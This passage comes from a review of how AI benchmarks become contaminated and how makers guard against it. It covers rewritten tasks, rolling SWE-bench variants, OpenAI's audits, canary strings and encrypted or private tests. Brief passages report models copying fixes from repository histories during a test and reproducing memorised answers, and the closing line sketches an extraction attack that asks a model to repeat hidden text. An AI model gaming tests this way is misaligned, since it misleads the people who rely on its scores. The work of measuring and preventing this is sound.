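Because the formula takes the absolute value before averaging, a question that became too hard cannot cancel out one that is still too easy. However, the clean Llama-2 model in the experiment had a low success rate on most GSM8K questions, so a method that made the contaminated model fail every question would score 0.22, better than the 0.38 for no treatment. The researchers therefore group the questions by the clean model's success rate and weight each group equally. With this change, failing every question scores 0.49, the worst result.

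An earlier method called LNE-blocking seemed to repair Llama-2 almost perfectly when measured by average accuracy, leaving a gap of 0.02. But the gap was 0.29 by the grouped measure, compared with 0.33 for no treatment. Hou and colleagues' method, RailCap, reduced it to 0.19, still more than half of the untreated gap. RailCap detects when the model is falling back on its single most likely answer, then makes the next word of that answer no more likely than the second most likely word. This requires control over the model's word probabilities, which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have.

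### LastingBench: changing the evidence

Some benchmarks give the model a long text and ask a question about it. *LASTINGBENCH* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) keeps the question but changes the text so that the memorised answer becomes wrong. If the text places something in Dubai, for example, the new version might place it on Mars.

The method first looks for leaked questions. It flags a question if the model answers it correctly without the text, fails a reworded version, or gives the old answer to a question with the opposite meaning. DeepSeek-R1 then reasons through the question, and a search program uses this reasoning to find the passages that contain the evidence. A language model writes several contradictory versions of those passages, and a formula selects one:

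$$\text{PPL}(q) - \text{PPL}(q \mid C)$$

PPL is perplexity, $q$ is the question and $C$ is the rewritten passage. Fang and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign that the passage strongly contradicts what the model knows. But the value is high when the passage makes the question easier to predict, so it seems to measure relevance more than contradiction.

They revised between 61% and 81% of the questions in four benchmarks. The true leakage rates are probably much lower, because a model may know a fact without having seen the test, or fail a paraphrased question because its answers are unstable. Most scores fell after the revision. On HotpotQA, which requires facts from several documents, GPT-4o's share of exactly correct answers fell from 69% to 45% and DeepSeek-V3's from 72% to 42%. A few models improved on another benchmark, MuSiQue.

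It is unclear how much of the drop comes from lost memorisation. Fang and colleagues had no clean and contaminated versions of the same model, so they could report only the drop itself. Replacing the answer with a random alternative already lowered GPT-4o's score to 49%. A text that places a well-known building on Mars may also confuse a model that has never seen the question, or lead it to treat the text as unreliable. Testing a clean model on both the original and rewritten benchmarks would separate these effects.

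The basic idea would suit agent tasks, where the answer often depends on the environment. Changing the records in a database makes a memorised answer wrong, although a memorised query may still return the right one.

### Rewriting the code around an agent

Sun and colleagues tested models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on question answering, so their results may not carry over to stronger models or to agents. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues studied agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They first checked what the models remembered by showing them each bug report piece by piece, without giving them access to the code. For every model, human experts saw signs of memory in more than 65% of the tasks, and in over 18% the model recalled details of the actual repair or its tests.

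The researchers then reworded each task's bug report, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered the definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the fault without changing what it does. The renaming is consistent, so if `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, "Query" becomes "Ledger" in other names too. A program translates the agent's commands back into the original names so the project still runs. After reordering or rewriting, the project had to pass the tests it passed before and still fail the ones that reveal the bug.

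| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Reworded report | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| New names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| New order | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Rewritten code | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

Rewording the report made almost no difference, which fits Sun and colleagues' findings on minor edits. Changing the names had the largest effect. A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, scored 14.4 points lower with all four changes, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

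To find out whether the changes simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied them to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The agent solved 19 of these tasks (17.3%) both with and without the changes. If the changes had reduced its success in the same proportion as on the old tasks, it would have solved about 14 or 15, and chance could hide a difference that small. The number of steps is stronger evidence, because the changes made GPT-5.4-mini take 76% more steps on the old tasks but only 8% more on the new ones.

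The agents had therefore probably relied on familiar names, but this does not necessarily mean that the test had leaked. SWE-bench uses popular projects such as Django, a toolkit for building websites, and a model can learn their structure from manuals and ordinary code. On one Django task, the agent took 37 steps with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and submitted the same repair both times. People who work with Django benefit from an agent that knows its structure. Renaming keeps the agent from using this knowledge as well as any memory of the test, so the lower score does not predict how well the agent would work on the real project.

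### Whether low fidelity is a fault

For questions about a single fact, fidelity and resistance can be impossible to combine. A model that learned from a leaked question that water freezes at 0 °C can answer every rewording of that question. Suppose a contaminated model answers all the updated questions correctly. Resistance, $r$, is then equal to the clean model's accuracy on the update. If $p$ is the clean model's accuracy on the original and $f$ is fidelity, that accuracy can be at most $p + (1 - f)$, so

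$$f + r \leq 1 + p$$

With an original accuracy of 60% and a fidelity of 0.95, no rewording can raise resistance above 0.65. In a sense the contaminated model's score is valid, since the model can now recall the facts being tested. But it has learned only those facts, and the questions were meant to sample a much larger field.

A benchmark maker can change more in tasks that require a procedure. In an SQL task, for example, they can change the tables and the request so that a memorised statement fails but the task still requires the same skills. A program can make similar changes using a well-designed template.

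In the published version of their study, Sun and colleagues explain that low fidelity does not necessarily mean a poor benchmark, but it is a sign that the new questions may differ in difficulty or purpose and that the old answers may no longer be correct. Someone then has to check the questions, so the update is no longer automatic.

This is a good reason to want high fidelity in a repaired benchmark, but not in a new test of the same ability. Two good exams in the same subject do not have matching questions. If a model answers 60% of each correctly and the questions have nothing to do with each other, pairing them at random gives an expected agreement of

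$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$$

A regenerated set of database tasks could have a fidelity this low and still be a good replacement. For a new test, it is more useful to check whether clean models get similar average scores on both versions and rank in the same order. Average accuracy is appropriate here because nobody expects results on individual tasks to match, though it is misleading for a repaired question.

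Fidelity can still help find mistakes in a new set when each task replaces a particular old one. If most clean models solve the old task but fail the new one, the new task's reference answer may be wrong.

### When the updated version leaks

Sun and colleagues contaminated their models only with the original questions, so their resistance figures do not cover later models that also train on the published update. Fang and colleagues suggest that their rewritten texts are harder to memorise, because four models had a higher training loss (a measure of prediction error) on the revised version of one benchmark than on the original. But a model can have a higher loss on the revised text and still learn the new answers as well as the old ones.

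Training on a reworded version can also improve results on the original, although the size of the effect varies. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded MBPP exercises raised accuracy on the originals of those exercises by only about 2 percentage points, compared with 17 for exact copies. It raised accuracy on the other MBPP exercises by about 7 points. Hou and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained three models on paraphrased GSM8K questions and tested them on the original wording. By the grouped measure, training on the paraphrases produced 70% to 89% of the difference from the clean model that training on the originals did. Publishing several reworded versions could therefore make leakage worse, since models could learn the same content from any of them.

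Chen and colleagues generate new names and a new layout from a random seed instead of making a single fixed update. A model then cannot memorise the exact version it will be tested on, but the underlying repair is still the same. Researchers could test this kind of protection by training a clean model on one set of rewritten tasks and measuring how much it improves on another set made from the same originals.

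## Using tasks newer than the model

A rewritten task usually keeps part of its old solution. Benchmark makers can avoid this by collecting tasks that first appeared after a model's training cutoff. If $d_t$ is the date on which task $t$ appeared and $c_m$ is the cutoff of model $m$, the model takes only the tasks in

$$T_m = \{t : d_t > c_m\}$$

A fair comparison of two models needs tasks newer than both models' training cutoffs. Suppose a benchmark gains 50 tasks a month and it is now the end of December. A model with a cutoff at the end of June has 300 clean tasks. One with a cutoff at the end of September has 150, and only those can be used to compare the two. Later cutoffs leave fewer clean tasks, so the benchmark's makers have to keep adding new ones. Benchmarks that do this are called rolling, or live.

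LiveCodeBench took this approach in 2024 with problems from programming contests. Unlike DebugBench, it dates the problems themselves. A contest problem needs only one short program, but a coding agent needs a whole project to work in, with all its software installed. People used to set this up by hand, which *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports took over 200 hours for SWE-Gym. Monthly updates became practical once language models could do most of the setup.

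### How SWE-rebench collects and checks tasks

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, automate the whole process for Python projects on GitHub:

1. **Finding candidates.** A program links bug reports to the code changes that resolved them. The project must have accepted the change, which must include new or altered tests and affect at most 15 files. About 450,000 changes yielded 153,400 candidates.
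2. **Installing the project.** A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the project's installation notes and writes up to three sets of instructions. If one fails, the model corrects it using the error messages. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects.
3. **Running the tests.** At least one test must fail before the developers' fix. After the fix, all the failing tests must pass and the others must still pass.
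4. **Judging quality.** A fine-tuned version of the same model predicts whether the report is clear, whether the tests are fair and how hard the task is.

This produced 21,336 tasks, of which 294 formed the first version of the benchmark.

The quality labels are the weakest part. The model agreed with human judgments of clarity 79% of the time, but always giving the more common answer would have done just as well. For the fairness of the tests, it agreed 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer.

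The SWE-rebench team runs every model itself, five times per task and with the same simple agent software. It marks a result as potentially contaminated if any task is older than the model's release.

Each round uses a newer set of tasks, and the old ones become public. In June 2026, *swe-rebench-leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) published 860 old tasks in monthly sets. These tasks can still test models released before the tasks appeared.

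SWE-bench-Live is a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built at Microsoft. According to its documentation, 50 tasks are added to the full set each month, while two smaller subsets stay fixed. Scores on the subsets can therefore be compared over time, but newer models are more likely to have trained on those tasks. In December 2025, Microsoft warned that Claude 4.5 might have seen the answers, since its knowledge extended to July 2025. Some tasks also stop working over time, so Microsoft advises testers to run the reference solutions three times first and leave out any task whose solution fails.

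### Scores on old and new tasks

Badertdinov and colleagues compared scores on new tasks with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a fixed set of 500 tasks from the original SWE-bench:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

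All four models did worse on the new tasks, but those tasks may be harder. Engineers had removed unclear tasks from SWE-bench Verified, while Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new tasks may be impossible to solve from their descriptions.

Comparing the two DeepSeek versions is more informative because both were tested on the same tasks. The newer one scored 4.5 points higher on SWE-bench Verified but no higher on the tasks from March and April. This could indicate leakage or training aimed at tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified. The evidence is weak, though, because the newer version also led by 2.6 points on SWE-rebench tasks from January.

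Zhang and colleagues found a larger gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the agent program OpenHands, solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live. Difficulty matters a lot here too, since the agent solved 48% of the SWE-bench-Live tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fix changed more than 100 lines.

The SWE-bench-Live tasks date from January 2024 to April 2025, and the tested version of Claude is from February 2025. The fixes for the oldest tasks were probably online before Claude's training ended, yet Claude did not do clearly better on those tasks. An ordinary fix on GitHub therefore seems to help a model little. Fixes for the tasks in a famous benchmark may help more, because people copy and discuss those tasks far more often.

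### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is an example of what happens to a popular benchmark when its tasks aren't renewed. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each task. Zhou and colleagues found about a tenth of it in StarCoder's older training data. By September 1, 2026, the top score on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard was 97%, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models.

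OpenAI itself stopped reporting scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and leakage. For the first, the company selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82:

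- In 49 tasks, the tests require a detail that the description does not mention. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that uses another name fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests check additional behaviour. One description covers a single bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, but the tests cover three.
- The other seven have various faults.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed, so the figure of 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500, but OpenAI did not audit the remaining 362.

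Faulty tests can also reveal leakage, because a model can pass some of them only by guessing an unstated detail or reproducing it from training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task required the parameter `edit_only`. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django, the project the task came from, had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark.

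The 97% score on Vals AI's leaderboard supports the same conclusion. The model failed only 15 tasks, so if Vals AI used the same tests, it passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Either the engineers overestimated how hard these tasks were, or the model knew or guessed many of the missing details.

To look for leakage directly, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task. GPT-5 could see the description, the fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details. One judge model rated the leakage in each answer, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in the cases rated as strong. OpenAI published one strong example for each model:

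| Model | What GPT-5 revealed | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The task's ID and part of its description | The two new lines of code in the fix |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The task's ID and the subject of the change | The file, the method, and the deleted code with its comment |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The task's ID | Details of the description and the whole fix, with line numbers |

The Gemini example is the most convincing because the model was given almost no information. GPT-5.2 put the two lines too early in the method, where they would break some logins, although OpenAI describes its answer as the exact fix. Claude quoted code that the fix deleted, but it could also have learned that code from an older copy of the project.

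OpenAI concludes that all three models had seen some of the tasks or solutions in training. But it gives no leakage rates, and its examples do not show how much leakage raised the models' scores. Chen and colleagues' experiment with renamed code on the same benchmark gives a better idea of the effect on scores, although the renaming also removed legitimate knowledge of the projects.

### How SWE-bench Pro has fared

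OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. When OpenAI questioned models about these tasks, it found fewer and milder cases of leakage, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it, following a second audit described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public set). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but the true share could be higher because only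 flagged tasks received these reviews.

Many of the faults were the same as in SWE-bench Verified, but some tests accepted incomplete fixes. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the leading model must have passed some of them.

The second audit did not cover leakage in training data, but there are signs of it. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points to footnotes in the developers' announcements. OpenAI's footnote for GPT-5.5 mentions evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that its checks flagged some of the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied fixes from the projects' stored histories during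 the test.

Regularly replacing the tasks would have reduced leakage through training, but it would not have fixed the faulty tests. Rolling benchmarks also use tests that developers wrote to check one particular change, not every valid solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) does this with 100 tasks written by engineers. Before a task is released, its grader must give the reference solution full marks and the unchanged code zero. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader must also correctly judge alternative, lazy and deliberately deceptive solutions. These checks should catch many tests that are too strict or too weak, but they take more work per task than an automatic pipeline.

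### Predicting newly published text

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measures how well base models predict newly published text, including news, fiction, scientific papers and program code. It uses no tests or reference answers. Tan, Li and Shen compared 80 models on their July 2026 collection, which has 500 samples in each of 14 categories.

A model that predicts a text well can also compress it well. A method called arithmetic coding gives likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes. In theory, a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. If $p(s)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole text $s$, and $n$ is the text's length in bytes (units of eight bits), the compression rate is

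$$100 \cdot \frac{-\log_2 p(s)}{8n}$$

For example, a text of 100 bytes normally takes 800 bits. If the model can encode it in 56 bits, its compression rate is 7%. Lower rates are better. Gemma-4-31B averaged 6.0%, with 4.2% on Python code and 9.2% on English fiction.

Models that compressed technical text well also tended to score higher on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test. This suggests that compression reflects more than skill at predicting style, although leakage may have affected the MMLU scores. The method avoids errors in answer keys and training on a particular question format because it uses neither. However, it is weak evidence of how well a model works as an agent, since a model may predict the text of an SQL query well but fail to check a table first when it should.

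Tan and colleagues warn, based on earlier studies of contamination, that a recent publication date does not guarantee a clean test. A news article from July 2026 may quote an old speech, and a new program may contain functions copied from an older one. The researchers remove near-duplicates from their collection, but a passage that appears there only once may still have appeared many times in training data.

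### New tasks with familiar solutions

Agent tasks can also be newer than their solutions. A bug reported this month may need a fix that another project made years ago. SWE-rebench's pipeline checks when a task appeared, but not whether an equivalent solution already existed.

Drawing tasks from many projects helps a little, because a model then gains less from knowing any one project well. The February 2026 round of SWE-rebench had 57 tasks from 46 projects, while all of SWE-bench comes from 12. Searching for semantic duplicates, as Spiesberger and colleagues did, would be a more direct check.

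A model can also practise on older tasks that resemble the new ones. Badertdinov and colleagues published their 21,336 tasks partly as training material, so a later model may have practised on thousands of tasks from the same pipeline.

### Unknown and changing cutoffs

Many developers do not disclose a training cutoff, and some training may take place after the date they give. SWE-rebench uses the model's release date instead, since a model cannot have trained on anything that appeared after its release. This stops working if the developer updates the model without changing its name, so testers should use a version with a fixed date where one is available.

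Using the model's release date is cautious, but it leaves the newest models without clean tasks until newer ones are available. The February 2026 round included a version of GPT-5.4 dated March 5. Under SWE-rebench's rule, the model's result is potentially contaminated, even though its training data may have ended months earlier.

### Changing difficulty and small samples

Scores can also change between rounds when the models do not. The February scores below come from SWE-rebench's leaderboard, and AI-Radar, a technology news site, reported those for January:

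| Model or agent | January 2026 (48 tasks) | February 2026 (57 tasks) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 52.9% | 58.4% | +5.5 |

The new tasks may have been easier, but the team also changed the rules. It removed the 80-step limit and the worked examples in the prompt. For some tasks, it began to tell agents the names of functions that the tests call, which prevents faults like the one with `get_annotation`. Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, improved much less than the same model in SWE-rebench's software. The changes to SWE-rebench's software may therefore explain part of the rise, but two rounds this small are not enough evidence to be sure.

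The simplest solution is to compare models only within a round. To compare across rounds, researchers can use models that took part in both. If those models typically gained 14 points, a new model that scores 60% in February would probably have scored about 46% in January. This correction is rough, since GLM-5 gained nearly 21 points. It also requires the team to keep testing older models, and 63 of the 97 entries on the February leaderboard had no result.

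With 57 tasks, a score of 65% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The leaderboard lists an error of 0.66 points for Claude Opus 4.6, but that measures variation between repeated runs on the same tasks and leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Differences between models are somewhat more certain because all the models are tested on the same tasks, but the top ten were only 5.3 points apart, or about three tasks.

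SWE-rebench has since moved to larger, less frequent rounds. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that the next round had 110 tasks from March, April and part of May 2026, which reduces the margin to about 9 points. Tasks are plentiful, since *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) collected 32,079 of them in 20 programming languages without manual checking. But a round that covers several months also includes more tasks older than the newest models, so fewer of those models can get a clean score.

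## Keeping the test out of training data

Benchmark makers who keep their tasks out of training data can use them for longer than a rolling benchmark can, but every way of doing this relies on someone's cooperation:

| Method | What outsiders can see | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | The scores, and perhaps a few sample tasks | Whoever runs the test, and the model's provider |
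| Public generator with a secret seed | The program and some practice tasks | Whoever holds the seed, and the model's provider |
| Encrypted file | Every task, after decryption | Everyone who decrypts the file |
| Canary string | Every task, in plain text | Model developers, and everyone who copies a task |

### Private test sets

A private test requires someone to bring the tasks and the model together. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe a system called TRUCE that offers two ways to do this. The owner of the tasks can host the model, in which case developers trust the owner to test it properly, or both sides can use a secure computing environment. Such arrangements can limit how often developers test their models, and the cost puts open-source projects at a disadvantage.

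Developers of commercial models rarely hand over the weights, so testers usually send the tasks to the developer's servers. This exposes more with agent tasks than with quiz questions, because the developer receives the instruction, every tool output and every command the agent writes. If the agent succeeds, this record includes a working solution. Only the verifier and the reference solution stay with the tester, and the rest remains secret only if the developer doesn't train on it.

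### Publishing the generator but not the seed

*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tests models on calculations from medical physics, such as how thick the wall of a treatment room must be. Ten public programs generate the tasks from seeds. Seeds 0 to 9 produce a public practice set, while the 1,200 test items come from secret seeds. A standard cryptographic function derives the secret seeds from a 32-byte key, so nobody can predict them without the key. If the test leaks, a new key will produce a new test.

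Nusrat also published a hash of the test items' parameters. The hash does not reveal the parameters, but if Nusrat discloses them later, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that they are the original ones. This check would expose a benchmark maker who replaced the items that a favoured model had failed.

As with PARAMETR-Bench, keeping the seed secret does not stop developers from training on thousands of other tasks from the same programs. When a language model generates the tasks, a seed also may not reproduce its output exactly, so the makers of a benchmark like LifelongAgentBench could publish their prompts, sampling program and checks, keep the generated tasks secret, and release a hash of the files.

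### Encrypted files and canary strings

Encryption makes the tasks look like random characters, so a model learns nothing useful if the file ends up in its training data. Benchmark makers often publish the password next to the file, because they mainly want to prevent accidental collection. BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, protects its answers this way. The protection ends when someone posts the decrypted tasks.

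A canary string is a unique marker added to the tasks, which stay readable. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, the practice began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Its makers wanted the string in every task and every discussion of the benchmark, so that developers could filter both out of their training data. Many later benchmarks put the BIG-bench string inside their own longer one, so that a developer who filters for the BIG-bench string would also remove the new benchmark, even without having heard of it.

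The canary string can also show that the filter failed. BIG-bench's string has 32 hexadecimal digits, which allow about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ combinations, so a model that reproduces it must have learned it somewhere.

The string works only if developers know about it and choose to exclude text that contains it. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that a developer who wants a higher score can ignore it. The string also has to stay with the task, because the filter will miss a question that someone copies into a forum without it.

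### Whether developers respect canary strings

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists five models that have reproduced canary strings: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The last two came out in November 2025, more than three years after BIG-bench introduced canary strings.

*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reported that Gemini 3 could reliably output the BIG-bench canary string. According to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, Dave Orr of Google then confirmed that the company searches its training data for the contents of tests and not for the string, which explains why the model could output it.

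*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* considers searching for benchmark content weaker than filtering by canary string, because a search would miss any benchmark that Google had not thought to exclude. The post also expects a search to miss a blog post containing a model's worked solutions, or ornithologists discussing a test question about hummingbirds. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's search should catch both, with or without a canary string. The commenter would still use both methods. They miss different leaks, since a content search needs a list of benchmarks and a canary filter needs an intact canary string.

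Anthropic does use both. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report published with the model, describes three filters:

- For question-and-answer tests, the company removes documents that contain at least five exact pairs of questions and answers.
- For longer tests, it removes documents that share more than 40% of their 20-grams (runs of 20 tokens) with a test.
- It removes documents that contain the BIG-bench canary string or a similar one from the Alignment Research Center, sometimes along with related documents.

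The second filter is easy to evade, even by accident. One changed token breaks all 20 runs that include it. If a copy of a long test differs in one token out of every 33, only about 39% of its runs still match, and the filter leaves the copy in the training data.

Anthropic's filters missed reworded questions from the AIME mathematics competition, along with official solutions and answers written by models. In one example, Claude had to find a probability as a fraction and add the numerator and denominator. It made a small mistake and arrived at 27,903/32,768. These numbers add up to 60,671, but Claude wrote 237, which is the correct answer. Anthropic takes this as a sign of memorisation and recommends adding canary strings to models' answers as well as to the tests.

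It is unclear why Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce a canary string despite the filter. Anthropic says unusual formatting can hide test documents from its filters, so a line break in the middle of the string might be enough to hide a document. A model that knows the string has not necessarily seen the tests, because the string also appears in ordinary posts about canary strings. Some developers also add Terminal-Bench's string to training tasks they generate themselves, which makes a model's knowledge of the string even harder to interpret.

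### Why private benchmarks also saturate

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish between the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (ICML, 2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues studied saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. They took most of the benchmarks from developers' reports and widely cited papers. For each one, they recorded 14 properties and the scores of the five best models.

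Let $s_1$ and $s_5$ be the highest and fifth-highest scores, and $n$ the number of test items. With the researchers' default settings, the uncertainty of the difference between the two scores is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

and the saturation index is

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right)$$

The index is 1 if the five models have the same score and approaches 0 as their scores move apart. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the scores were 99.2% and 98.2%, so the index is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

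This count depends heavily on the formula for the standard error. The usual formula divides by $n$, while this one divides by $\sqrt{n}$, so it treats the 500 problems as if there were only 22. The researchers did this to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. With the usual formula, the index for MATH-500 would be 0.14. When they tried that formula on all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although the benchmarks ranked in much the same order.

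Akhtar and colleagues found similar levels of saturation in public and private benchmarks, and conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If 29 of the 60 are saturated, four chosen at random have about a 6% chance of all being unsaturated, so a simple comparison of the two rates would not have been statistically significant even if none of the private benchmarks had been saturated. The study also compares saturation at one point in time, not how quickly each benchmark reached it.

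Individual cases show more clearly that a secret test can saturate. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few examples. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94% on the private puzzles after training on the public ones. In MedPhysBench, four models scored between 99.3% and 100% on the calculations the first time Nusrat ran the test. The seeds were secret, so an earlier leak of the test items could not explain those scores.

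Leakage can even make a benchmark look less saturated. Suppose the five best models all score 60% on a test of 500 tasks, so the saturation index is 1. If one of them learns leaked answers and scores 90%, the index falls to about 0.002, and the benchmark seems to distinguish between models very well. If the other four learn the answers too, the index returns to 1.

Keeping a test private protects the validity of its scores, but doesn't necessarily keep the test useful for longer. If every leading model can do the tasks without having seen them in training, the test's makers need harder ones.

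### How Cursor's own code reached Grok 4.5

Cursor, which makes a programming tool with built-in AI agents, tests models on a private benchmark called CursorBench. Epoch AI describes the benchmark's tasks, such as finding a bug or restructuring code, as ambiguous and spread over several files. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), Cursor's engineers record real questions they asked a model, which become the tasks, and the code changes they then submitted, which become the reference solutions. The company replaces the set every two to three months. Much of the code is internal, so other developers are unlikely to collect it from the web.

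In July 2026, Cursor released Grok 4.5, which it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor said the exact effect was unclear, left the benchmark out of the announcement and removed the data for future models.

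A snapshot of the codebase leaks the environment an agent works in. It also leaks the solution to any task if engineers had already merged its code change, but the announcement does not give the number of these tasks. Seeing the environment alone could help an agent, since agents did worse on SWE-bench Verified after Chen and colleagues renamed the projects' files and functions. Cursor could estimate the effect by checking whether Grok 4.5 does unusually well on tasks from before the snapshot, compared with later tasks and with other models.

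Keeping the benchmark private protected it from outside developers but not from its owner, Cursor, which also trains models. Outsiders do not have the codebase, so they could hardly have discovered the problem themselves and depended on Cursor to report it. Cursor has since returned to the benchmark and reports a score of 48.6% for Grok 4.7 on CursorBench 4.1.

### Tests that a model can answer but not learn from

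Al-Lawati and colleagues want to make secrecy less dependent on trust by publishing tests in a form that is useless for training. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the original test, $\phi$ the encoding and $\mathcal{M}$ the model. They call $\phi(\mathcal{D})$ contamination-resistant if it meets two conditions:

- **Inference utility:** $\mathcal{M}(\phi(\mathcal{D}))$ gives valid results on the task.
- **Unlearnability:** training steps on $\phi(\mathcal{D})$ fail to improve the model's generalised performance.

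The second condition seems too weak. Memorising answers raises a test score without improving general performance, so the definition should also require that training does not raise the score on $\mathcal{D}$ itself.

The proposal also requires that the original text be too difficult or expensive to recover, that the model give nearly the same answers to the encoded test as to the plain text, and that testers be able to convert the encoded test for other models.

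The mechanism relies on how a transformer, the usual type of language model, processes text through $L$ layers. In each layer, every token receives a key, which helps the model find information relevant to later tokens, and a value, which contains that information. The model caches the keys and values to avoid recalculating them for every new token. To begin its answer, it needs only this cache and the last token's hidden state (a list of numbers) before the final layer.

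Pretraining, by contrast, needs the tokens themselves, because the model learns by predicting each one from those before it. For a question of $t$ tokens with the answer $Y$, Al-Lawati and colleagues would therefore publish

$$\left(\{K^{(l)}_{1:t},\, V^{(l)}_{1:t}\}_{l=1}^{L},\; h_t^{(L-1)},\; Y\right)$$

Here $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values in each layer $l$, and $h$ is the hidden state. The question is missing, but the answer is in plain text so that testers can score the results.

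Models differ in their internal representations, so a cache from one does not work directly in another. Benchmark makers would encode the test with one or more widely used "anchor" models, and testers would use a mathematical mapping to translate the cache for the model being tested. They could reuse the mapping for later tests from the same anchor. Al-Lawati and colleagues base this on earlier research that joined parts of different networks with little loss. They argue for the approach in a position paper and have not yet demonstrated it on a benchmark.

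In Llama 2 7B, the cache file for 100,000 tokens would take about 50 GB, compared with roughly 0.4 MB for the text. The strongest compression the paper discusses keeps 0.7% of the cache, or 350 MB, with a reportedly subtle effect on performance.

The risk that someone could recover the test from the cache is probably a bigger obstacle than storage. Earlier studies recovered text from the caches of models with an older type of attention, although the attack worked much less well on newer types. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest adding noise, disguising the cache or withholding the anchor model. A simpler attack may be to add an instruction to repeat the text above, since a model that can answer a question from its cache can often quote the question too.

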